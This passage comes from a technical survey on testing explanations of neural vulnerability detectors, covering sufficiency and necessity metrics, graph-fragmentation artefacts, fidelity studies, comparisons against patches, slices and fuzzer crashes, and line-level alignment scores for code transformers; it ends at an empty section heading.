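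The comparison is a little uneven, because feed-forward output was copied at two layers and attention output at only one. Feed-forward output from an unrelated program also closed 29.5 per cent of the gap, and the main intervention corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Still, much of the difference between the two versions arose in the feed-forward layers, which attention maps don't show.

Models can also follow names instead of what the code does. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short Python functions whose names or comments contradicted their behaviour. Accuracy in predicting the output fell by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading name or comment. The size of the drop isn't typical of ordinary code, because the study only included examples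 that produced a conflict in at least one of the models.

Patching hidden states between matching and conflicting versions had the strongest effect at the changed words in early layers and at the final token in late layers. In the layers between, the effect was concentrated in very few tokens, typically one per run. Patching whole hidden states locates the information but doesn't identify the links that carried it there.

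In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied the roles variables play, such as adding up a total or keeping the largest value so far. A role depends on how a variable's successive values are computed, so it is closer to data flow than to the syntax of a single statement. They used code property graphs to label roles in 126,926 files and trained probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

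Giving the variables neutral names hardly affected the probes. When an edit removed a variable's role, the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a classifier given only the text. But they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables, so the score often fell but stayed high enough for the probe to predict the old role.

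Vasson and colleagues then shifted the models' hidden states in directions associated with a role during code generation. This often changed the variables' roles but frequently broke the program. Among programs that still passed their tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the models contain information about roles, but only weak evidence that the models use those directions to write correct code.

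## Testing attributions by changing the graph and rerunning the model

As with transformers, an analyst can test an explanation of a graph network by changing the program graph according to the explanation, rerunning the trained network and checking whether the predicted label changes. Such tests don't require a record of where the bug is. One example is descriptive accuracy, which removes high-scoring nodes.

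### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if the network still predicts the same label from the explanation alone. It is necessary if the label changes once the explanation is gone. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) borrows both ideas from causal inference to score explainers. For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with explanations $R_i$ and a network $f$, the two rates and their harmonic mean are

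$$PS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(R_i) = f(G_i)], \qquad PN = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(G_i \setminus R_i) \neq f(G_i)], \qquad F = \frac{2\,PS\,PN}{PS + PN}$$

Suppose that, out of ten functions, nine keep their label when only the explanation remains, and three change label when the explanation is removed. Sufficiency is then 0.9, necessity is 0.3, and their harmonic mean is 0.45.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, score a single graph by changing it at random many times. Let $\delta_C$ be the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the label, and $\delta_R$ the share of changes inside it that do so. Then

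$$\mathrm{Suf} = e^{-\delta_C}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec} = 1 - e^{-\delta_R}$$

With shares of 0.1 and 0.3, the scores are 0.90 and 0.26, and their harmonic mean is 0.40. According to the paper, necessity reaches 1 when every change inside the explanation alters the label, but the printed formula gives at most 0.63. A perfect explanation would therefore have a harmonic mean of only 0.77, so these scores aren't comparable with the simple rates above.

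### A correct explanation can score zero

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that still produces the label, can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a classifier that answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any single edge is a trivial explanation and is fully sufficient. Removing that edge leaves the others, so the answer stays "yes" and necessity is zero. The harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity is therefore also zero.

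The single edge is still a complete reason for the answer, but not the only one, so an explanation would have to include every edge to get a necessity above zero. Code can be redundant in the same way. If a detector flags any function with an unchecked copy, and a function contains two, an explanation that marks one of them is correct but has zero necessity. A low necessity score can therefore mean that the explainer marked the wrong code or that other code was also enough to produce the answer. Reporting sufficiency and necessity separately at least shows which of them is low.

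*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same explanation can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

### Unfamiliar graphs

A prediction can change after a deletion merely because the remaining graph is unfamiliar to the network, as the results on the pruned film graphs suggested. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) used artificial graphs to separate this effect from the loss of evidence. Each graph contained a house-shaped or a grid-shaped pattern, which alone determined its label. They deleted edges outside the pattern first, which removed no information about the label, but accuracy still fell. The drop disappeared when they trained the network further on graphs with the same kind of deletions, so the unfamiliar shape of the graphs had caused it.

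This can badly distort comparisons between explainers. Amara and colleagues also ran a keep-only test that included random scores and inverted scores, which rank the irrelevant edges highest. The inverted scores performed best on a dataset of images turned into graphs, and the random scores performed best on one of the artificial datasets.

### Why deletion treats edge types unequally

Deleting any edge of a syntax tree splits it in two. Other edges in a code property graph may still connect the two parts, but syntax edges matter most for keeping the graph connected. The table shows this for `f`, whose graph has 16 nodes, including the entry and exit markers. Connectivity here ignores edge direction.

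| Edge type | Single deletions that split the graph | Pieces after deleting the whole type | Pieces after keeping only this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 6 of 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Control flow | 1 of 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Data flow | 0 of 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Control dependence | 0 of 1 | 1 | 15 |

Deleting the syntax edges breaks the graph of `f` into ten pieces, while deleting the data-flow edges leaves it connected. If fragmented graphs disturb the network, syntax will look more necessary than data flow even when the network relies on both equally. Keeping only one edge type can also favour syntax, because the syntax tree stays nearly intact while the data-flow graph is mostly isolated nodes.

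The network has probably seen graphs with missing data-flow edges in training, since program-analysis tools overlook some of these edges, but no parser produces a literal `8` without a parent node.

### Fragmented graphs in malware detection

*On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much fragmentation matters. The researchers used control-flow graphs from 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs and trained a three-layer network that reached 94.74 per cent accuracy. Five explainers scored the edges, and the network then classified each program from a subset of those edges.

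Choosing the highest-scoring edges regardless of their position often produced disconnected pieces. The alternative method started from the top edge and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that touched the part already chosen. With GNNExplainer's scores, this nearly doubled accuracy for subsets with less than 90 per cent of the edges, although both methods used the same scores and the same number of edges.

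Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the network classified little more than half of the fragmented graphs correctly at best. If the test set had the same mix, labelling every program malicious would be about 81 per cent accurate. The network must therefore have labelled many fragmented malware graphs benign, so fragmentation shifted its predictions towards benign.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues also tested whether the explainers' scores were consistent. They made 20 slightly altered copies of each graph, ten with random nodes removed and ten with random edges removed. They kept the copies that passed a check on the network's internal representation and still got the original label. For each explainer, they measured the range across these copies of the change in the model's output after removing the explanation, and of the change when keeping only the explanation. The removal scores varied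 little, and the keep-only scores varied somewhat more.

A narrow range shows that a score is repeatable, but it can't reveal a bias that affects every copy, such as one that could come from using the same kind of deletion each time. Discarding copies whose label changed also leaves out the cases where the network was least stable.

### Matched deletions and rewiring

One control is to delete random edges of the same types and in the same numbers as those in the explanation. If an explanation contains three data-flow edges and five syntax edges, the control removes three other data-flow edges and five other syntax edges from the same graph. Suppose removing the explanations changes 60 per cent of labels and the control changes 45 per cent. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that the explainer identified the right edges.

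However, deleting the same number of edges of each type can still disrupt the graph by different amounts. In `f`, cutting off the unused parameter `m` isolates one leaf, while deleting the edge from the body to the `if` statement isolates nothing. A stricter control would also match the number of pieces the graph is left in. Even then, it tests the choice of edges within each type, not the importance of the type. If all data-flow edges matter equally, deleting random ones has the same effect as deleting the marked ones, so the difference is zero.

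Rewiring keeps every edge but changes what it connects. In `f`, an analyst could swap the targets of the syntax edges to `8` and `buf`, which gives `n < buf` and `memcpy(8, src, n)`. The result is still a tree with 13 edges, so a change in the label can't come from fragmentation. The data-flow edge into the comparison could also be changed to start at `m` instead of `n`. That produces the data flow of the faulty version of `f`, although the comparison node still contains `n`. Rewired graphs can therefore be unfamiliar too, because their edges don't match the code in their nodes.

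### Retraining and random weights

*GInX-Eval* retrains the network so that it is not tested on unfamiliar graphs. It removes the highest-scoring edges from every graph, trains the network further on the reduced training graphs and measures its error on the reduced test graphs. Amara and colleagues applied this to twelve explainers and six datasets. Deleting random edges generally hurt accuracy more than deleting the edges ranked highest by GradCAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, PGExplainer or RCExplainer.

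Redundancy also limits this test, because accuracy may hold steady until the last of several interchangeable edges is removed. In a dataset of molecules, removing half of the edges at random still left accuracy at 85 per cent. Because the test involves retraining, its result also doesn't describe the original network.

The missing edges in the reduced graphs can even reveal the label. Suppose an explainer marks the edges around `memcpy` in functions the detector flags, and different edges in other functions. The retrained network could learn that a disconnected `memcpy` means "vulnerable". Its accuracy would stay high, so the explanation would look uninformative even though it marked the right edges.

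The analyst can also leave the graph unchanged, replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the explainer again. If syntax edges get 60 per cent of the relevance with the trained weights and 58 per cent with the random ones, that share depends little on what the network learned. Several random copies are better than one, since a single copy may be unusual. This check would be useful for the histograms from BGNN4VD, where SmoothGrad gave high relevance only to syntax edges. It can only expose bad scores, because scores that change with the weights may still be wrong.

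### Fidelity across vulnerability detectors

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten explainers on seven vulnerability detectors, four based on graphs and three on token sequences. They used synthetic programs from SARD and real functions with known vulnerabilities, and explained only the vulnerable samples that the detectors caught. Their main measure, fidelity, compares the detector's output before and after masking. For graphs, they masked the contents of up to seven nodes and left all edges in place. This avoids fragmenting the graph but can't show which edges mattered.

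The scores varied greatly between detectors and datasets. On the synthetic programs, GNNExplainer's removal scores were highest for IVDetect and lowest for Devign. Keep-only scores were high for every method, even for nodes chosen at random, so they barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

Explanations with high fidelity also missed much of the code that triggered the bug. For GNNExplainer on IVDetect, fidelity was between 74 and 92 per cent, but the explanations covered between 7 and 64 per cent of that code. Part of the range in coverage may reflect the number of marked nodes, because one node can't cover several lines.

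Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for vulnerability detection. But an explanation that misses the bug can still be faithful to the detector, even though it is poorly aligned with the task. The researchers' own results suggest that these detectors had learned something other than what causes the bugs. When they repaired vulnerable programs by hand in new ways, the detectors recognised only 10 to 32 per cent of the repaired programs as safe, compared with 74 to 98 per cent for the original repairs.

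Their other evidence is harder to interpret. They masked one to three random nodes or tokens, 100 times per sample, and looked at the maskings that flipped the label. Depending on the detector, 43 to 90 per cent of these touched no code that triggered or repaired the bug. But most code in a function is irrelevant to its bug. If a tenth of the nodes were relevant, random maskings of this size would miss all of them about 81 per cent of the time. Unless we know the actual rate, a figure of 80 per cent doesn't show that the detector was especially sensitive to irrelevant code.

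### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose training new networks with the help of explanations. During training, a penalty discourages the new network from responding to nodes outside the explanation. The researchers then test it on graphs that differ systematically from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The score for an explainer $E$ is the relative gain over a network trained without explanations:

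$$EGS(E) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_E - \mathrm{Perf}_{base}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{base}} \times 100\%$$

If performance rises from 60 to 63, the score is 5 per cent.

They trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets, using eight explainers and four kinds of graph network. As a check, they also trained networks with the correct explanations. This always improved performance in their main table, which covers one kind of network, but the gains ranged from 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. With another kind, it sometimes made performance worse.

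Many explainers scored exactly zero on the dataset with planted triangles, more because of the procedure than because of the explainers themselves. The procedure reduces an explainer's results to one typical pattern, which here was often three nodes in a row. That pattern occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had nothing to apply to.

The reported scores are also optimistic, because each is the best result over several test sets. For example, gains of −4, −1 and 2 per cent on three test sets would be reported as 2 per cent.

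Zhang and colleagues want explanations to identify what causes the label, which is closer to task alignment than to faithfulness. If a detector relied on one project's variable names, an explanation that correctly showed this would probably get a low score, because a new network trained to focus on those names would do badly on other projects.

### Networks that explain themselves

Some networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction. One component selects a subgraph as the explanation, and another predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that the explanation can be unrelated to the real reason for the prediction, even though it seems faithful by design.

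In their example, the label depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selecting component can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the green node for one label and only the violet node for the other. The predictions are perfect, but the explanations contain only nodes that are irrelevant to the label. The same could happen with program graphs, because every function has an entry and an exit marker. A detector could select the entry for safe functions and the exit for vulnerable ones, regardless of which edges it used to decide.

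Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of self-explaining network to give misleading explanations on four datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations closely matched the ones the researchers had chosen, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Standard tests often missed them. On the red and blue graphs, a keep-only test rejected 12 to 32 per cent of the misleading explanations, and a removal test rejected 15 to 27 per cent. A new test that combines several kinds of change to the rest of the graph rejected about half on those graphs and 94 to 100 per cent on images and molecules. Networks can also give misleading explanations without being deliberately trained to do so.

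Removal tests are especially doubtful for such networks. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that these networks are never trained on the graph that remains after the explanation is removed.

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, take a different approach, in which the explanation is an exact breakdown of the network's own calculation. They replace the usual layers with B-cos transforms, which respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as a learned weight vector $w$ of length 1:

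$$\lVert x \rVert\; |\cos(x, w)|^{B}\; \mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x, w))$$

For an input of length 1 and $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. For any particular graph, the whole network then amounts to multiplying the node features $x$ by one matrix, which itself depends on the features $X$ and the edges $A$:

$$\hat{y} = W^{*}(X, A)\,x$$

Each node's contribution is its part of this product, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. If the call in `f` contributes 1.2, the comparison 0.5, the declaration −0.2 and every other node 0, the output is 1.5.

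On three datasets with known answers, the overlap between the top nodes and the correct ones was 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The best rival methods reached 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63. The method also lowered F1 on some tasks, for example from 0.80 to 0.72 on a set of chemical compounds.

B-cos networks explain an output without deleting anything from the graph, so unfamiliar graphs can't distort the explanation. But an exact contribution doesn't predict the effect of a deletion. Removing the comparison from `f` would also change the matrix, so the output might not fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

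The contributions also belong to nodes, not edges. If the parameter `n` contributes 0.4, the breakdown doesn't show whether that contribution reached the output through a syntax edge or a data-flow edge, because the matrix combines all routes. Groß and colleagues leave contributions from edges to future work. The method can't explain existing Devign or ReVeal models because their gated layers don't have the required form, so an analyst would have to build and train a new detector.

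## Testing attributions against patches, slices and crashes

An analyst can also compare an explanation with a record of the bug made without the model, such as a developer's patch, a program slice or a crash. This comparison measures task alignment. It is evidence about faithfulness only if the detector used the code in the record.

### Patches and slices

A repair is the easiest record to obtain. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, use much the same test as Chu and colleagues, which counts an explanation as accurate if it marks at least one line changed by the repair. This test is lenient, and it doesn't work when a repair only adds code. Ganz and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow in the XML library Libxml2, where the whole repair is a check in two new lines. Those lines aren't in the vulnerable version, so no explanation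 of it can mark them.

Hu and colleagues' stricter record is a forward slice, which starts from the variables in the changed statements and follows data and control dependences to every statement those variables can affect. In the faulty version of `f`, the slice would contain the comparison `m < 8` and the call to `memcpy`. It would leave out the declaration of `buf`, although readers need it to tell that 8 is the right limit.

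To compare the marked lines $P$ with the slice $G$, they divide the number of lines in both sets by the number in either:

$$IoU = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Their worked example is a buffer overflow in a decoder for JBIG2 images. These are the five lines in its slice, shortened:

```c
/* 11 */ int new_height = y + image->height + page->end_row;
/* 13 */ if (page->image->height < new_height) {
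/* 14 */     jbig2_error(..., new_height);        /* debug message */
/* 15 */     jbig2_image_resize(..., new_height);
/* 19 */ jbig2_image_compose(ctx, page->image, ...);
```

The height on line 11 can be negative. The condition on line 13 is then false, so the page doesn't grow and line 19 writes past its end. The fix changes the type of `new_height` to unsigned.

GNNExplainer, applied to Devign, marked lines 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 15 and 21. Lines 11 and 15 are also in the slice, and the two sets together contain ten distinct lines, so the overlap is 2 out of 10, or 0.2. The published line numbers allow the same calculation for the other five explainers. Among these, DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an input with its response to a neutral reference input, and SubgraphX searches for one connected piece of the graph.

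| Explainer | Lines marked | Also in the slice | Lines in either set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 11 | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| PGExplainer | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| SubgraphX | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| GNN-LRP | 10 | 4 | 11 | 0.36 |
| GNNExplainer | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

All six marked line 11, so all count as accurate by the patch test. The overlap separates them better, but it needs a baseline. Marking all 22 lines of the function would score 5 out of 22, or 0.23, which is higher than GNNExplainer's score. The slice is also imperfect, because an explainer gets credit for marking line 14, which only prints a debug message.

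### What six explainers found in four detectors

Hu and colleagues ran the six explainers on Devign, ReVeal, IVDetect and DeepWukong, a graph convolutional detector that takes program dependence graphs as input. They trained all four detectors on the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul and the corresponding non-vulnerable ones. For each detector, they explained only the vulnerable functions it had detected.

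The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 62 to 65, with precision between 52 and 54 per cent. If the vulnerable and repaired groups are equal in size, as the pairing suggests, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. The detectors had therefore learned little about the difference between the two, and even a perfect explanation of their predictions might not have matched any of the slice.

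The explainers disagreed strongly. To measure agreement between two sets of marked lines, Hu and colleagues use the Dice coefficient:

$$Sim(P_1, P_2) = \frac{2\,|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1| + |P_2|}$$

In the JBIG2 example, the raw outputs of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer share five lines, which gives 10 out of 15, or 0.67. When each explainer could mark only a fixed share of the nodes, from 1 to 20 per cent, its average agreement with the other five stayed below 35 per cent for every detector and below 25 per cent for ReVeal. Two random selections of 20 per cent of the nodes would agree about 20 per cent on average, so some of these figures are close to chance.

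Disagreement between explainers doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong. If a function has two unchecked copies, one explainer may mark the first and another the second, and both may be right. But the explanations can't all be complete, and a developer who sees only one can't tell what is missing.

No explainer reached 70 per cent against the patches and slices. GradCAM and DeepLIFT did best, followed by GNNExplainer, and PGExplainer and SubgraphX did worst. There is no random baseline either. Hu and colleagues blame the detectors for the poor results of the last three methods, which change the graph and check whether the label changes. An inaccurate detector may give a changed graph the wrong label, so the method marks the wrong code. This is a reasonable account of why the explanations miss the bug, but it doesn't make them unfaithful.

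### Stability and robustness

For the stability test, Hu and colleagues trained a second version of each detector with slightly different settings, such as another batch size or, for Devign and ReVeal, four message-passing layers instead of six. The F1 scores stayed within five points of the originals. The researchers then compared the explanations for functions that both versions flagged. In the JBIG2 example, PGExplainer marked eight lines for the first version of Devign and six of those eight for the second, a similarity of 0.86.

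SubgraphX reached about 80 per cent on three of the detectors. GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged below 40 per cent, although GNNExplainer reached 100 per cent on IVDetect. Hu and colleagues count low stability as a weakness, but two networks with different numbers of layers may use different evidence, and a faithful explainer should then produce different explanations. High stability doesn't show that an explainer is faithful either, since one that always marked the first line of a function would be perfectly stable.

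In the robustness test, Hu and colleagues used the same detector but rewrote each function with a tool called CloneGen, without changing the function's meaning. CloneGen first renamed all variables, then added other kinds of rewrite, up to 15 kinds in total. Hu and colleagues kept only functions for which the detector had flagged the original and all four rewritten copies.

No explainer's similarity reached 61 per cent, even when only the variable names had changed. PGExplainer was the most robust, with over 60 per cent after renaming and over 35 per cent after all 15 rewrites. GNNExplainer's similarity was below 25 per cent after renaming and below 10 per cent after all 15. The first ten kinds of rewrite hardly altered the graphs, but the last five added nodes and edges, and these reduced similarity the most.

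Renaming identifiers shouldn't affect an explanation if the detector uses only data flow, but it may change the detector's evidence if the detector also uses names. GNNExplainer might also give different answers for the same function because it starts each run from random mask values. Running every explainer twice on unchanged code would show how much of the difference comes from the rewriting.

### Steering a fuzzer with explanations

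Crashes don't depend on anyone's choice of repair. A fuzzer is a program that runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, and a directed fuzzer favours inputs whose execution comes close to chosen lines. In their 2023 study, Ganz and colleagues used the lines that an explainer had marked as the fuzzer's targets. The procedure has five steps:

1. A detector classifies a function, and an explainer scores the nodes of its graph.
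2. Each node's score counts towards the lines that the node covers, divided by the number of those lines. Otherwise, the function node would add its full score to every line.
3. The ten highest-scoring lines become the targets of AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, which runs for one hour. The tested program contains extra checks that turn many silent memory errors into crashes.
4. A debugger replays each crash, with a breakpoint at every marked line.
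5. Three measures compare the marked lines with the crashes, and the whole procedure runs five times.

The first measure is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct execution paths. Without this division, random targets could score well simply because they spread the fuzzer over more code. The second is how many breakpoints the program hits on its way to a crash, and the third is how far the hits are from the crash.

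The second and third measures offset each other's weaknesses. A program's opening lines run before every crash, so marking them produces hits, but these lines may be far from the failure and tell a developer little.

Ganz and colleagues tested Devign and ReVeal on old versions of three C programs: Libxml2, the Flash library Libming and the image library Giflib. These versions contained 65, 69 and 8 known vulnerabilities or bugs, respectively. Devign was 70 per cent accurate on its test data, and ReVeal 78 per cent. As a baseline, Ganz and colleagues marked random lines inside functions known to be vulnerable.

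| Explainer | Breakpoint hits | Distance to crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

All four explainers beat random lines on both measures, but even with GNNExplainer, most of the suggested breakpoints played no part in the crashes. Ganz and colleagues conclude that explainers designed for graphs work best. GNNExplainer's results support this, but PGExplainer, also designed for graphs, did worse than SmoothGrad on both measures.

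The crashes per path are weaker evidence. An explainer designed for graphs came first in four of the six combinations of detector and program. Two of the four explainers were designed for graphs, so if all four were equally good, one of those two would come first in at least four combinations about a third of the time. GNNExplainer beat SmoothGrad by only 2.15 to 2.14 on Libming with Devign, and GNNExplainer did worse than random lines on Libxml2 with ReVeal.

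For seven known vulnerabilities, Ganz and colleagues also timed how long the fuzzer took to reproduce the crash. With targets from SmoothGrad, one Libming crash took three and a half hours, while an undirected fuzzer hadn't found it after 24 hours. The other six took 3 to 38 minutes, compared with 11 to 73 for the undirected fuzzer. Ganz and colleagues didn't test random lines from the same function as targets here, so some of the gain may come from sending the fuzzer to the right function.

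### What crashes leave out

A fuzzer can miss a bug because it never reaches the code or runs out of time, and some vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. A missing permission check, for example, may leak data while the program runs normally. Ganz and colleagues therefore advise against the method for small programs with few bugs, where they prefer human assessment of the explanations. Each explanation also steers the fuzzer, so explainers may be tested against different sets of crashes. A crash near a marked line may also come from a different bug.

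A crash may also occur far from the bug that causes it. In the Libxml2 example, one function counts the characters of a string. For a very long string, the counter overflows on line 6, and line 8 returns the wrong length. The caller then reserves too little memory on line 26 and crashes in `memcpy` on line 31. SmoothGrad marked lines 6 and 8, while GNNExplainer marked line 26, which is closer to the crash. Line 8 is part of the data flow that causes the crash, because it passes the wrong length to the caller, although Ganz and colleagues call it a false positive.

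The same example shows that faithfulness and task alignment can differ. ReVeal stopped flagging the code when Ganz and colleagues deleted lines 6 and 8, but still flagged it when they deleted line 26. The deletion test therefore favours SmoothGrad, although the crash measure favours GNNExplainer.

Ganz and colleagues prefer the crash measure because a deletion test evaluates an explanation using the same detector it explains. They compare this with an image classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. Deleting the water lowers the classifier's accuracy, so an explanation that marks the water scores well, although water isn't what makes something a boat. This is a good reason not to use deletion tests to find bugs, but an explanation that marks the water correctly identifies what the classifier used.

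### Why the two rankings conflict

Three explainers appear in both studies. Hu and colleagues rank them GradCAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer. In the breakpoint results, the order is GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GradCAM.

Differences between the records could explain the reversal. A forward slice includes the repaired statement and everything that depends on it, whereas the crash measures give higher scores for marking lines that run shortly before the failure. An explainer that marks causes will do better on the slice, and one that marks consequences will do better on the crash measures.

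The studies also differ in their training data and in how they selected and scored code. Hu and colleagues trained on pairs of similar functions, and Ganz and colleagues on about a million functions from three merged datasets, so their versions of Devign and ReVeal may have learned different things. One group took a percentage of the nodes, and the other took ten lines after reducing the scores of nodes that cover many lines. Ganz and colleagues also had to convert GNNExplainer's edge scores into node scores, using the harmonic mean of the edge scores at each node.

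So we can't tell from either ranking which explainer is more faithful. A fairer comparison would use the same detector, functions and marked lines with both records. The three fuzzed programs would suit this, because Ganz and colleagues used the developers' repairs to find the vulnerable versions, and those repairs could also supply the slices.

### Detection Alignment for transformers

Transformer detectors raise the same question for plain text. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, measure the match with a score they call Detection Alignment. They add up the relevance of the tokens on each line and rescale the totals to between 0 and 1. With $r_l$ as the relevance of line $l$, and $g_l$ as 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, the score is

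$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

This alignment measure extends the overlap measure used for slices to partial scores. It heavily penalizes relevance assigned outside the bug. Suppose a function has ten lines, and the flawed line scores 1 while the other nine score 0.5. The explanation ranks the right line first, but its alignment is only 1 divided by 5.5, or 0.18.

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers on each of three datasets and tested them all on Big-Vul. They scored relevance using first-layer attention, last-layer attention, AttnLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers), and integrated gradients.

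| Training data | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
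| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

Alignment is low everywhere, even for models with an F1 above 0.9. Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the correct predictions. The low scores from all four relevance methods support this conclusion because the methods work differently. The collapse in F1 when the training data comes from another dataset also supports it, and that result doesn't depend on an explainer.

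The alignment scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. An explanation that gave every line a score of 1 would get an alignment score equal to the fraction of lines that are flawed, which is 0.1 if one line in ten is flawed. About 40 per cent of the vulnerable functions were also too long for the models' input, so the software may have cut off the flawed line.

A vulnerable function that the detector labels safe gets an alignment of zero, which distorts the comparison between models. About 5 per cent of the test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.10 and never get a zero for a miss. CodeT5 trained on Devign also has an F1 of 0.10, and it has the highest alignment in the table.

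Models trained on the third dataset, PrimeVul, scored far lower, and CodeBERT's alignment was at most 0.0001. The model's F1 of 0.17 means it detected at least 9 per cent of the vulnerable functions, so missed vulnerabilities alone can't explain such low alignment.

In one Big-Vul function, the flaw is a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its length. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, flagged the function, but most of the relevance fell on other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, and the alignment was 0.04. Of Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`, so the model may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a warning sign. Supporting this explanation would also require knowing how often `memcpy` appears in Devign's safe functions.

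Pintore and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch can come from the explanation method instead of the model. They suggest choosing methods that have done well in tests with known answers.

### When the model uses other evidence

Comparing attributions with known answers can also mislead, as Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) warn in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. A network can reach the right label using evidence that isn't in the record, and a faithful explainer will then mark that evidence and fail the comparison. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews the pitfalls Faber et al. describe, all of which can occur in vulnerability detection.

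A detector might learn to recognise correct bounds checks and label everything else vulnerable by default. Its label for the faulty version of `f` would then come from a bias term, a constant that the network adds to its scores, rather than from any edge in the graph. An explainer can't find the bug in such a network because the network doesn't use the bug to choose the label. This is a serious possibility for code, since many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check.

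Redundant evidence is another pitfall, as it is for deletion tests. If the record contains two unchecked copies, an explanation that marks only one looks half wrong.

Trivial explanations cause the opposite error. If most slices contain a call to `memcpy`, a method that always marks `memcpy` will score well even though it uses no information from the detector.

The last two pitfalls concern the network. A poorly trained network may not have learned the recorded evidence, which is a real worry for the four detectors that Hu and colleagues explained. A network may also be unable to use that evidence because its design is unsuitable. DeepDFA, for example, can't distinguish the two versions of `f`, so no explanation of its output could correctly point to the wrong variable in the check.

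Faber and colleagues recommend artificial datasets designed to avoid these problems. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, take this further with ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs with planted evidence, such as triangles or house-shaped patterns. They designed it to avoid redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial answers. For graphs with several valid explanations, they compare the marked part $P$ with each valid answer $G$ in the set $\zeta$ and keep the best match:

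$$GEA(\zeta, P) = \max_{G \in \zeta} \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

In a function with two unchecked copies, an explanation that marks exactly one of them would then score 1 instead of 0.5.

Planted evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A network might recognise a house by the triangle of its roof, and an explainer that correctly marked only the triangle would lose points. High accuracy shows that a network has found evidence that works, but not that it uses every planted edge.

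The results also depend on the kind of evidence. SubgraphX gave the most accurate explanations on average in Agarwal and colleagues' artificial graphs, but it was among the worst when Hu and colleagues compared explanations with slices. SubgraphX searches for connected subgraphs, and the shapes planted in the artificial graphs are connected, but Hu and colleagues argue that connectedness matters little for vulnerabilities. Agarwal and colleagues also found edge explanations less reliable than node explanations, which is a problem for adding up edge scores.

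### A test with known edges

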